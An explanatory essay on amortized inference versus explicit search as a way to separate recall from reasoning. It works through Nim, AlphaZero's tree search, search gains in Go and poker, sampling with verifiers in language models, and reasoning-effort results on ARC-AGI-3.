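# Amortized inference and explicit search as the line between recall and reasoning

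## What instant answers and search are

Amortized inference and explicit search are two ways for a computing system to answer a question. In amortized inference, the system does most of the computation once, during training, and then maps each new question directly to an answer. In explicit search, it generates candidate answers or sequences of actions after the question arrives, compares them, and returns the best one it found. A chess program uses amortized inference if it plays whatever move its trained network rates highest, and search if it tries out thousands of continuations before it moves. Many strong programs combine the two.

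Speed alone does not show whether an answer came from recall or reasoning, because being quick and having been stored beforehand are different properties. They go together in simple multiplication, where most adults remember that seven eights are fifty-six but have to work out 17 × 23. Even in a very small game, however, an answer can have one property without the other.

### Three ways to play Nim

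In Nim, two players take turns removing one or more objects from any one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. Suppose the heaps hold 3, 4 and 5 objects. The player to move has twelve legal moves (three moves on the smallest heap, four on the middle one and five on the largest), and only one wins against a competent opponent.

One way to find it is to look it up in a table. During play, the heap of 3 can have four sizes (0 to 3), the heap of 4 can have five and the heap of 5 can have six, so 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 positions can arise. In 18 of them, the player to move loses against correct play. The table lists a winning move for each of the other 102. The player finds the row for 3, 4, 5, reads "take two from the heap of 3", and plays it. The table has no row for heaps of 3, 4 and 6.

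A search needs no table, only the rules. It works from the end of the game. A player who faces three empty heaps has already lost, because the opponent has just taken the last object. Every other position then falls under one of two definitions:

- a position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position;
- a position is lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won one.

A single heap is won, since the player can take all of it. Two heaps of one object each are lost, since either move leaves a single heap. Applying the definitions back to heaps of 3, 4 and 5 shows that only one move, reducing the heap of 3 to 1, leaves the opponent in a lost position. These heaps allow 431,128 different complete games, and a search that kept no record of the positions it had settled could repeat work many thousands of times. A search that kept a record would have at most 120 positions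 to settle, and its completed record would be the table.

The mathematician Charles Bouton published a third method in 1901. Write each heap size in binary and add the columns without carrying, so that a column with an even number of 1s gives 0 and a column with an odd number gives 1. Programmers call the operation "exclusive or", or xor:

$$
\begin{aligned}
3 &= 011\\
4 &= 100\\
5 &= 101\\
3 \oplus 4 \oplus 5 &= 010 = 2
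\end{aligned}
$$

If the result is zero, the player to move is in a losing position. If it is another number $s$, the player finds a heap whose size gets smaller when combined with $s$ in the same way, and reduces the heap to that size. Here $3 \oplus 2 = 1$, while $4 \oplus 2 = 6$ and $5 \oplus 2 = 7$, so the winning move is to reduce the heap of 3 to 1.

A move changes at least one binary digit of exactly one heap, so a sum of zero cannot stay zero. If the sum $s$ is not zero, some heap $h$ has a 1 in the column of the leftmost 1 in $s$. Replacing $h$ with $h \oplus s$ turns that 1 into a 0 and leaves the digits to its left unchanged, so the new number is smaller and the move is legal. The new sum is $s \oplus s = 0$. The empty board also has sum zero, so a player who leaves zero after every turn takes the last object.

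The same rule works for heaps of any size, not just 3, 4 and 5. For heaps of 20, 33 and 46, the sum is 27, and the winning move is to reduce the heap of 20 to 15. A table for that game would need 33,558 rows, but the rule works without one. Zhou and Riis (2022) note in *Impartial Games* that the work of computing the sum grows linearly with the number of heaps and logarithmically with their sizes. The rule takes a few steps, so "instant" is a slight exaggeration, but none of those steps involves trying out a line of play.

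| Method | Tries out moves after the question arrives | Answers positions nobody has listed |
|---|---|---|
| Table | no | no |
| Search from the rules | yes | yes |
| Binary-sum rule | no | yes |

The rule is as fast as the table and covers as many cases as the search, so an instant answer may or may not have been looked up.

### Networks and the terms around them

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, called weights, and passes the results to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. A forward pass is one run of an input through all the layers. For Nim, the network takes in the numbers 3, 4 and 5 and outputs scores. In a standard network, a forward pass takes the same amount of arithmetic whether the position is trivial or very hard.

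Game-playing programs commonly use two kinds of network. A policy network assigns a probability to each possible next move. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5, it would output twelve probabilities, and a good network would put nearly all the weight on reducing the 3 to 1. A value network estimates how well a position will turn out, and for the same heaps it should output a near-certain win. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go through self-play, uses both to guide a search.

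A search also needs a verifier, which is anything that checks or scores a candidate answer. For a finished game of Nim, the rules are enough, because they determine the winner from who took the last object. For a mathematical proof, the verifier may be a program that tests whether each line follows from the ones before. It can also be a trained network that grades solutions, though it can be wrong.

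Language models complicate the distinction between instant answers and search because they run a forward pass for every token (a word or piece of a word) they write, and each token becomes part of the input to later passes. A chain of thought is text in which the model works towards an answer before giving it. Asked the Nim question, a model might write out 011, 100 and 101, add the columns and then name the move. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, usually by reinforcement learning (training that rewards outputs which turn out well). OpenAI's o3 was an early example. Test-time compute is all the computation used on a question after training. If a model produces fifty separate answers to the Nim question and returns the most common, it uses about fifty times the test-time compute of a single answer.

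An instant answer here means one that a system gives without explicit search or written reasoning beforehand. A policy network playing its top-rated move gives an instant answer. So does a language model that replies to the Nim question with only the move.

### The contrast in symbols

Let $x$ be a question, $y$ a possible answer and $f(x,y)$ a score for how good that answer is. Search solves each question afresh:

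$$y^{*}(x) = \arg\max_{y} f(x,y)$$

That is, $y^{*}(x)$ is the answer with the highest score for this particular $x$. Amortization instead trains one function $g$ for all the questions at once, choosing its weights to maximize the average score over questions drawn from some distribution $p$:

$$\max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[f(x, g(x))\big]$$

Amos's *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) sets up the problem the same way but minimizes a cost function instead of maximizing a score.

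In Nim, let $x$ be a position and $y$ a move, and let $f$ be 1 if the move leaves the opponent in a lost position and 0 otherwise. Search computes $f$ for the moves available in the current position. Once trained, a network can take the position and output a move without computing $f$. Amos calls a model "fully amortized" if it has no access to $f$ when answering, and "semi-amortized" if it uses $f$ at that stage, typically to improve a first guess over several rounds. Semi-amortized models fall between the other two, and Amos draws the boundary at whether anything evaluates candidates against the objective once the question is known.

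A network can learn from solved examples or from the score alone, and the difference bears on whether an instant answer is something remembered. With solved examples, training pushes the network's output towards the known best answer $y^{*}(x)$. For Nim, these examples are rows of the table. *Meta Optimal Transport* (2022) applies amortization to finding the best way to move one distribution of mass onto another, and it trains on the score alone, without ground-truth solutions. A Nim network trained this way would get credit for winning moves without ever receiving a list of them, so its answers could not be copies of answers that someone had already worked out and given it.

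The benefit of amortization is speed. Amos gives the example of a variational autoencoder, which has two networks. One turns a short list of hidden numbers into an image. The other, the inference network, takes an image and outputs a probability distribution over the hidden numbers that could have produced it. For a batch of 1,024 images of handwritten digits, the inference network took 0.4 milliseconds, while solving the same problems from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds.

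The price is the amortization gap, which is how much worse the network's answers are, on average, than the best answers found case by case:

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[f(x, y^{*}(x)) - f(x, g(x))\big]$$

The gap can't be negative, because $y^{*}(x)$ is by definition the best answer available. It is an average weighted by $p$, so it can be small even when the network does badly on unusual questions. Suppose a Nim network picks a losing move in 12 of the 102 winnable positions. If $p$ gives all 120 positions equal weight, the gap is 12/120, or 0.1. If $p$ instead gives most of its weight to positions that come up in ordinary play, and the 12 failures are all in rare positions, the gap shrinks to almost nothing, though the network still fails in the same 12 positions.

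Cremer, Li and Duvenaud first discussed the gap in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), according to *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021). They trained autoencoders on three sets of images. Then, for one image at a time, they set aside the inference network's output and adjusted the distribution directly until its score stopped improving. The gap is the difference between the two scores, which they report in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. With the simplest kind of distribution, the gap was 1.34 nats for handwritten digits, 4.22 for pictures of clothing and 37.47 for a simplified set of small colour photographs. They used only 100 images for the last figure and 1,000 for each of the others. A larger inference network reduced the gap to 1.11 for the digits and 3.09 for the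 clothing.

Cremer and colleagues measured this gap on the training images, so unfamiliar questions can't explain it. A table holding the best answer for each of those images would have had a gap of zero, so the weights did not contain an accurate record of all those answers. This is some evidence against picturing a trained network as a lookup table, but it falls well short of showing that the network had found anything like Bouton's rule. A table that stored the answers imprecisely, or had too little room for them all, would also leave a gap.

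### Where the term comes from

"Inference" in this phrase has its statistical meaning of working out the probable hidden causes of an observation. The idea of training a network to do this in one pass is older than the name. In *The Helmholtz Machine*, Dayan, Hinton and colleagues (1995) noted that a rich model can generate each pattern in exponentially many ways, too many to add up. They instead maximized an easily computed lower bound on the probability of the observations. They paired the network that generates patterns with a recognition network, which proposes causes for a pattern without going through the alternatives. The inference network in a variational autoencoder descends directly from this recognition network.

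To amortize a cost is to spread it out. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) applied the word to inference in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*. Exact probabilistic reasoning takes a lot of computation, yet people recognize words, objects and scenes within a few hundred milliseconds, which leaves time for little more than a single pass from the senses to an interpretation. Stuhlmüller and colleagues proposed that people and robots face many similar problems and can do part of the work in advance. Their algorithms record samples from past problems, learn from them how to work backwards from observations to causes, and use what they have learned to speed up the next problem. A sampling procedure uses the learned steps as proposals, which it can still reject, so the method combines precomputation with fresh computation.

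Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, tested amortized inference in experiments on people. They contrast it with "memoryless" algorithms, which process every question independently, so answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones. Human vision doesn't work this way. In their example, most people struggle at first to make out a dalmatian in a blotchy picture, but once they have seen it, they see it effortlessly every time.

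In the main experiment, 146 people judged whether officers in a military hierarchy had defected to an enemy that was offering bribes. An officer defected with probability 0.7 if his superior had defected, and 0.3 if his superior had stayed loyal. One of the questions contained another as a component. When people answered the component first, their answers to it helped predict their answers to the larger question (a correlation of 0.28). When they answered it second, the correlation was -0.11 and not statistically significant. In a second experiment, people were also faster on the larger question if they had already answered the component. The correlation is modest, but the pattern fits the idea that people store partial results and build on them.

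In Gershman and Goodman's account, the simplest form of amortization is caching, which means storing the answer to a sub-question and reusing it when the sub-question comes up again. The Nim table, or a few rows of it, is an example. Amos later uses the same word for a function fitted across a whole range of questions, most of which nobody has asked before. That function could be a table or something closer to Bouton's rule, so "amortized" describes when most of the computing happened but not what form the result took.

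### A table or a rule inside the network

We can't tell from a trained network's speed whether it stores answers or computes them. A network that plays all 120 positions of the small game correctly might have stored 102 winning moves or might compute binary sums, and its play on those positions would look the same either way. Testing it on larger heaps would begin to distinguish the two.

Zhou and Riis ran an experiment close to this one. They built an AlphaZero-style program for Nim, with policy and value networks guiding Monte Carlo tree search (a search that repeatedly extends the most promising lines of play and averages their results). The program learned to play well on small boards. On larger boards, the policy network often gave the search no useful guidance and the value network did no better than guessing. The method could handle fewer than ten heaps, although Zhou and Riis would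 have expected it to handle fifty or more in such a simple game. They describe what the program learned as little more than "rote memorisation of frequently observed states".

Zhou and Riis's explanation is that each column of the binary sum depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even, a property called parity that is very hard for networks to learn from examples. If a single digit in a long random row is hidden, the visible digits carry no information about whether the total is odd. In chess or Go, a partial view of the board usually still gives some hint of who is ahead, and learning can build on hints. The result doesn't show that a network is unable to hold the rule, since they cite earlier researchers who set a network's weights by hand and got parity exactly right. Self-play training failed to find such weights, at least with the generic networks Zhou and Riis tried.

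Even applying the rule is not a clear case of reasoning, because Bouton worked it out in 1901. A player who has memorized the rule without knowing why it works can use it on heaps that no one has ever played, recalling the method from memory but computing an answer that was never stored there.

Suppose three Nim players each face heaps of 3, 4 and 5. One uses the table, one searches from the rules and one applies the binary sum, and all three take two objects from the heap of 3. Which of them recalled the move, which reasoned it out, and what test would tell them apart?

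## The view that reasoning is search and checking done on the spot

One answer to the Nim puzzle is that only the player who searched was reasoning. The player with the table recalled a move, and the player with the binary sum recalled a method. The searching player had stored only the rules, and had to find the move by trying alternatives after seeing the heaps. People who hold this view count an answer as reasoned if the system produced candidates and checked them after receiving the question.

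### Four versions of the view

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, proposed the "heuristic search hypothesis" in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). It holds that a system solves problems by "generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until it produces a solution structure". A symbol structure is any expression the system can manipulate, such as an equation or a chess position. They generalized the hypothesis from twenty years of building programs and said they could not derive it from anything more basic.

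In their account, stating a problem means specifying a generator, which produces possible solutions, and a test, which recognizes a real one. People have a problem when they know the test but their generator does not immediately produce something that passes. In chess, anyone who knows the rules can recognize checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves, so players propose moves and judge them by rough measures.

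Newell and Simon use this to answer a puzzle in Plato's *Meno* about how people can look for something they don't know, and how they would recognize it if they found it. Plato answered that people who seem to discover something are recollecting it from a previous existence. Newell and Simon reply that someone can have a test for a solution without having the solution, so finding one need not involve remembering anything.

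Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a mathematical version of this view in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). An energy function $E(x,y)$ gives a low number when the answer $y$ fits the question $x$, and inference means looking for the answer with the lowest energy. This is the formula for search from the previous section with the sign reversed. LeCun contrasts a fast mode, in which a policy turns perception directly into action, with a slow mode, in which the system predicts the outcomes of several courses of action and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. He associates reasoning and planning with the slow mode. He has also criticized language models for using the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question is.

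François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, puts more weight on novelty. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a high level of skill proves little if the system had enough practice. When he wrote about OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, he described ordinary language models as storing many small programs learned from text and using the prompt to fetch and run one. If an unfamiliar task needs a program that isn't stored, the system has to assemble a new one and try it on the task.

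Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning, focuses more on the checking. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues argued that language models are good at suggesting plans but unreliable at judging them. They proposed pairing the model with a sound verifier, which never accepts a faulty plan. The verifier reports what is wrong with each rejected plan, and the model tries again. Any plan the verifier accepts is guaranteed to work, however the model came up with it. A better model only makes success faster or more likely.

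These four accounts differ on what a system searches through, but they lead to similar expectations. A reasoning system should put more effort into harder questions and compare alternatives. Its answers should also depend on a check, so a worse check should lead to worse answers.

Newell and Simon's own lecture contains an exception to the second of these expectations. To solve $AX + B = CX + D$, a competent student subtracts $CX$ from both sides, then subtracts $B$, then divides by $A - C$. The student never considers an alternative or backtracks. Newell and Simon call the example unusual, "even pathological", but they still count it as search because each step modifies the last expression to bring it closer to the form $X = E$. Their notion of search is therefore wider than the one that most of the evidence below concerns.

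### What AlphaZero does before each move

AlphaZero fits the view well, because its search and its learned networks are separate parts that researchers can study one at a time. Its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, used nearly the same search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes that search in detail.

The search builds a tree of positions, starting from the one on the board. For every move $a$ from a position $s$, it stores the network's prior probability $P(s,a)$, the number of times it has tried the move, $N(s,a)$, and the average value of the positions it reached that way, $Q(s,a)$. It then repeats a cycle called a simulation:

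1. Selection: starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves down the tree to a position the search has not examined yet.
2. Expansion: add that position's legal moves to the tree, with the network's prior for each.
3. Evaluation: take the network's estimate of who will win from there, between −1 and 1.
4. Backup: go back up the path, add one to each visit count and update each average with the new estimate.

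In strong play the program makes the move with the most visits. "Most promising" in the selection step means the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where $N(s)$ is the total number of visits to the moves from $s$. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has rarely tried. Each visit to a move shrinks its bonus, while visits to other moves slowly raise it, so the search never permanently abandons a move with a positive prior. The constant $c$ sets how much the bonus counts. In the original AlphaZero it grows slowly as the search goes on, according to *AlphaDDA* (2021).

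Suppose a program with this search faces Nim heaps of 3, 4 and 5. Its policy network gives a prior of 0.7 to move A, taking the whole heap of 3, and 0.3 to move B, taking two from that heap. Without searching, the program would choose A, but only B wins. After A, the opponent can take one from the heap of 5, leaving 4 and 4, and then win by copying each move in the other heap.

In this example, $c = 1$ and every move starts with an average of zero. The values below are invented, but the scores follow from the formula. All of them are from the point of view of the player choosing between A and B.

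| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried | Value returned | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A (higher prior) | +0.2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.30 | A | −0.8 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.42 | B | +0.4 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.66 | B | +0.6 | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.70 | B | +0.5 | −0.30 | 0.50 |

In the first simulation, the value network wrongly rates heaps of 4 and 5, with the opponent to move, as slightly good. The second simulation goes one move further, to the two equal heaps, which the network correctly rates as bad. This drops A's score below B's. If B's average stays at 0.5, the search does not return to A until the sixteenth simulation, when B has 13 visits and A has 2. The program plays B.

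The comparison between the moves depended on the value network's estimates, because none of these simulations reached the end of the game, where the rules would have determined the result. The network's estimate for the same line of play had been wrong one move earlier. Looking ahead helped because the network could evaluate the second position more accurately than the first. If it had been wrong about both, the search would have favored A for longer, possibly until time ran out.

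Search also changed AlphaZero's choice of move in a real game against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, show AlphaZero's search tree for its thirtieth move at stages between a hundred and a million simulations. The preferred move was at first a pawn advance to c6, but AlphaZero eventually advanced another pawn to d5.

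### How much search added in Go and poker

The AlphaGo Zero paper directly compares playing Go with and without search. Silver and colleagues entered the full program in a tournament alongside its "raw" network, which played the move with the highest probability. They rated the players on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games. Programs that searched had five seconds per move.

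| Player | Searched during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | no | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points to the same network. By the standard Elo formula, the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games. That chance is too small to measure directly, and the rating gap between players this far apart depends partly on their results against players in between, but the effect of search is clearly very large. The raw network rated almost 700 points below AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. With search, the program rated more than 1,400 points above AlphaGo Lee.

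The bottom two rows are less favourable to the view. AlphaGo Fan used search when it beat Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion. AlphaGo Zero's network, without looking ahead, came within 89 Elo points of AlphaGo Fan, which corresponds to winning about three games in eight against it. If an instant answer is only recall, then recall was nearly enough to match a program that searched. The comparison shows that search greatly improves a good network, but it does not show what the network was doing when it chose a move.

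Noam Brown, who built poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University and later worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, came to a similar conclusion from poker. In the lecture slides *RL for LLMs* (2026), he recalls that the annual competition between poker programs had become a contest to build ever larger models. In 2015 his team's program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four top professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds per hundred hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). Claudico relied mostly on a strategy computed in advance. Its successor, Libratus, searched much more during play and beat four top professionals in 2017.

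Between those matches, Brown and his adviser Tuomas Sandholm measured the effect of search in a medium-sized version of poker. In a 2024 TED talk, Brown said that letting the program think for about 20 seconds in a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times bigger and training it 100,000 times longer. This is one researcher's summary of his own work on one game, and the benefit of search relative to model size and training could be very different elsewhere. The two matches against professionals are weaker evidence of the effect of search than that measurement, since Libratus differed from Claudico in more than its search. Still, the poker result agrees with the one from Go, even though a poker program can't see its opponents' cards and so doesn't know the exact position it is in.

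### Sampling and checking in language models

When Brown spoke to Imbue, an AI company, for its podcast, he was still at FAIR, Meta's research laboratory. He pointed out that language models were getting larger and training for longer while the computation they spent on each answer stayed fixed. The simplest way to spend more is to ask the same question many times. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of being right, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right, known as pass@k, is

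$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.05$, the chance that at least one attempt is correct is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. The system still has to pick out a correct attempt, and how well it does so depends on the check.

One option is to return the most common answer. Brown gives the example of Minerva, a Google language model trained for mathematics, whose score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 33.6% to 50.3% with majority voting. The gain stopped before 100 samples, as one should expect, because a vote finds the answer the model gives most often. If the model gives the right answer in 5% of its attempts and the same wrong answer in 10%, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win.

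A verifier can pick out a rare correct answer. Suppose 5% of a system's attempts are correct, and a proof checker accepts all of those and no wrong ones. The system then succeeds whenever at least one attempt is correct, which happens 92% of the time with fifty independent attempts. If the verifier is instead a trained model that also accepts 5% of wrong attempts, then out of every 10,000 attempts it accepts 500 correct ones and 475 wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only a 51% chance of being right. Sampling more makes the verifier more likely to accept something, but doesn't improve those odds. This arithmetic supports Kambhampati's insistence on a sound verifier.

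Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) make a more general case for checking in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*. They compare two ways to train a language model to use a budget of $H$ tokens. In the first, the model imitates $n$ correct solutions from an expert, which may include false starts and backtracking. In the second, the model instead writes $n$ attempts of its own, and an annotator or program labels each one right or wrong. In both cases, the model's final score is higher the earlier in its budget it reaches the correct answer.

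Imitation can provably fall short of the best achievable score by an amount that grows like $H/\sqrt{n}$, where $H$ is the token budget and $n$ is the number of examples. The shortfall with labels grows like $H/n$. If $H$ and $n$ are both 10,000, then ignoring constants, the shortfall is 100 for imitation and 1 with labels. When the number of examples grows in step with the token budget, the gap between the methods grows like $\sqrt{H}$, so checking becomes more valuable as the budget increases.

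The proof assumes that, before this training, the model's attempts at a problem vary widely in score and that it has a reasonable chance of producing one somewhat better than its average. Varied attempts are hard to imitate, but a learner with labels can choose among them. Setlur and colleagues found both properties in the models they examined. In experiments on mathematics problems with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, the verifier-based methods' lead grew with the token budget. Sampling several solutions and keeping the one a verifier scored highest also beat S1, a model trained to imitate long solutions.

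These results support the idea that good answers depend on a check, though not necessarily one made on the spot. Setlur and colleagues class a method as verifier-based if it uses correctness labels in training, when answering, or both, so a model that learned from labels still counts if it answers without a verifier. They explicitly set aside the difference between a model trained to search within its own chain of thought and a program that runs a search around the model. Their theorem therefore doesn't show whether reasoning requires checking after the question arrives.

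### One model at six effort settings

If reasoning is work done on the spot, a model should do better when allowed to do more of it. Developers now let users choose how much a model reasons, so this is easy to test. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores for one model at six reasoning settings. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player must work out the rules and the goal. Human testers could solve all of them.

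ARC Prize ran the test with two harnesses, the programs that connect the model to the games. With the standard harness, the model carried forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed conversations that grew too long.

| Effort setting | Score with notes only | Cost | Score with reasoning preserved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
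| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The scores in the first column rise from "low" to "max", as the view predicts, and the gains get smaller towards the top. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this levelling off as typical of models tested at several reasoning levels.

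The rest of the table is harder to reconcile with this view. With notes only, the model did twice as well at "none" as at "low". With its reasoning preserved, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, perhaps because scores that high leave little room for improvement. Cost did not rise with effort either, and "max" was the cheapest setting in both columns. A model that thinks longer about each action may need fewer actions, so the setting is a poor measure of total computation. No setting in the table corresponds to the raw network in Go, because even at "none" the model acts many times, sees what happens and can write notes between actions.

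Memory seems to have mattered more than effort. OpenAI had found something similar with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that preserving the model's reasoning and condensing its history roughly tripled its score while it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. A system that keeps its earlier results doesn't have to work them out again, as with the Nim search that records settled positions.

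Better evidence of search came from a third setup, in which ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to solve the maze, added rules for combat and patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened in the game. Across the games, its tools included search algorithms and planners, so both the search and the checking could be observed directly. ARC Prize cautions that the result should be credited to the model and its tools together.

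### The objection from brute force

A program can search without seeming intelligent. The Nim search from the previous section needs more computation for larger heaps, compares every legal move and uses the rules to determine who won, so it meets all of the view's criteria for reasoning. If search were enough for reasoning, the most wasteful program would reason the most. Yet the version that keeps no record works through the same positions repeatedly, and few people would call that thinking.

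Newell and Simon saw the difficulty and denied that more search means more intelligence. In their account, a problem is hard because solving it without intelligence would take a large amount of search, and intelligence reduces that amount by narrowing the choices. A search tree with $B$ branches at every position and a depth of $D$ moves has about $B^D$ lines of play. With 30 moves to consider at each turn, looking six moves ahead means examining 729 million lines. A player who can narrow the choice to three good moves at each turn has only 729 to examine.

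Chess players and programs differ in this way. According to DeepMind's article *AlphaZero* (2018), by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, a human grandmaster searches hundreds of moves per decision, AlphaZero tens of thousands, and the best conventional programs tens of millions. In their 2018 paper, Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish 60 million. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost six, and it still won a match when it had a tenth of Stockfish's time. AlphaZero searched far more selectively than Stockfish, but it did not necessarily use less computation, because it ran a large neural network on each position, using specialized chips.

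Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency supports the same reply, and ARC Prize measures that efficiency by counting actions. With its reasoning preserved and its effort at "max", Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A program that tried every action in turn might finish the same games, but it would need many more actions.

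The reply works against the simple version of the view, which treats any search as reasoning, and leads to a better version, in which reasoning is search guided by knowledge of where to look. But Newell and Simon thought that in chess this guidance came largely from memory. They estimated that a master needs to recognize about 50,000 patterns, each linked to moves worth considering, and they wrote of "substituting recognition for search". AlphaZero's priors also guide its search, and they too were in place before the game began.

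Enough knowledge of this kind removes the need to search through possible solutions. In Newell and Simon's example, two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Someone could try every arrangement, but it is much quicker to notice that the missing corners are the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour, so no arrangement can work. Newell and Simon would give a system that found this argument high marks for intelligence. They also suggest that the solver may still have searched, but for a good way to represent the problem instead of for an arrangement.

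That defence works for a person who discovers the colouring argument while looking at the board, but not for someone who read it in a book or a Nim player who learned the binary sum, because somebody else did the searching years before. AlphaZero is in between. It compares moves during the game, but the networks that propose and evaluate those moves were trained beforehand, and much of its search's advantage over brute force comes from what was already stored in their weights.

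## The view that search over learned pieces is still recall

AlphaZero's reliance on trained networks suggests a stronger claim, that search itself is a slow kind of recall. If a system has already stored every step it can propose and its judgements of those steps, then search only selects something that was there before the system received the question.

### What a search takes from training

Suppose a language model writes many solutions to a mathematics problem and a second model scores them. The first model can only propose steps to which its training gave some probability, and the second scores the solutions by standards it also learned in training. After the question arrives, the search only has to keep track of the solutions, compare their scores and return the best one, which a few lines of code can do.

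Training can also teach a model where to search. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to suggest up to ten ideas for tackling a problem, such as drawing a tree diagram. A 32-billion-parameter model, whose weights stayed fixed, then tried to solve the problem using those ideas, and the small model was rewarded when the large one succeeded. On 1,000 hard problems kept out of training, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts was right rose from 19.0% to 39.2%. The small model's ideas also helped a 70-billion-parameter model from a different family, so some of what the small model had learned about searching applied beyond the model it was trained with.

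Researchers have made narrower claims, about what reinforcement learning adds to a model, that point towards this view. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concluded that current reinforcement learning methods give language models no fundamentally new ways to reason. *What Broke & Why* (2026) is blunter about this training: "It does not expand." None of the work discussed here defends the strongest form of the view, that any search over learned pieces is recall. That form is still worth answering because it is so easy to infer from the fact that the pieces were learned.

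### Making 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8

A small arithmetic puzzle shows what is wrong with the argument. The player has to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, using each of them once, by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing. There is only one solution:

$$\frac{8}{3 - 8/3} = \frac{8}{1/3} = 24$$

Most adults learned all four operations in primary school, but they don't know this combination of them. The numbers can go in 4! = 24 orders, the three operations between them can be chosen in 4³ = 64 ways, and the brackets can be placed in five ways. That makes 24 × 64 × 5 = 7,680 expressions. Because the 3 and the 8 each appear twice, only 1,920 of these are different, and just one of them equals 24.

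The puzzle is hard because the right first step looks wrong. Multiplying 3 by 8 gives 24 immediately, but there is no way to use the other 3 and 8 and still end with 24. Of the fourteen possible first steps, only 8 ÷ 3 leads to the solution, and it gives an awkward fraction.

Knowing how to add and divide does not provide the roughly 11 bits of information needed to pick one expression out of 1,920, so solving the puzzle takes more than recall, even though the player selects only from things already learned. Similarly, writing a novel is not remembering it, even though the novelist selects only from words already in the dictionary.

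Someone who has seen the puzzle before may remember the answer. That is recall, and it differs from the first player's case because this person has stored the combination as well as the pieces.

### Whether a conclusion can be new

A defender of the view could reply that the solution was never new, because the four numbers and the rules of arithmetic already determined it. This reply raises a general philosophical problem that Jaakko Hintikka, a Finnish logician, called the "scandal of deduction" in *Logic, Language-Games and Information* (1973). The conclusion of a valid inference can't be false when its premises are true, so it is hard to explain how anyone can learn something from the conclusion that the premises didn't already contain.

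The problem is sharpest under a measure of information that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap worked out in the early 1950s. A statement carries more information the more possibilities it rules out, so the information in $A$ is $-\log_2 P(A)$. If $B$ follows from $A$, then "$A$ and $B$" is true in exactly the same cases as $A$ alone:

$$-\log_2 P(A \wedge B) = -\log_2 P(A)$$

A conclusion that follows from a set of premises adds zero bits of information to them. By this measure, a mathematician who proves a theorem from axioms learns nothing, even if finding the proof took thirty years.

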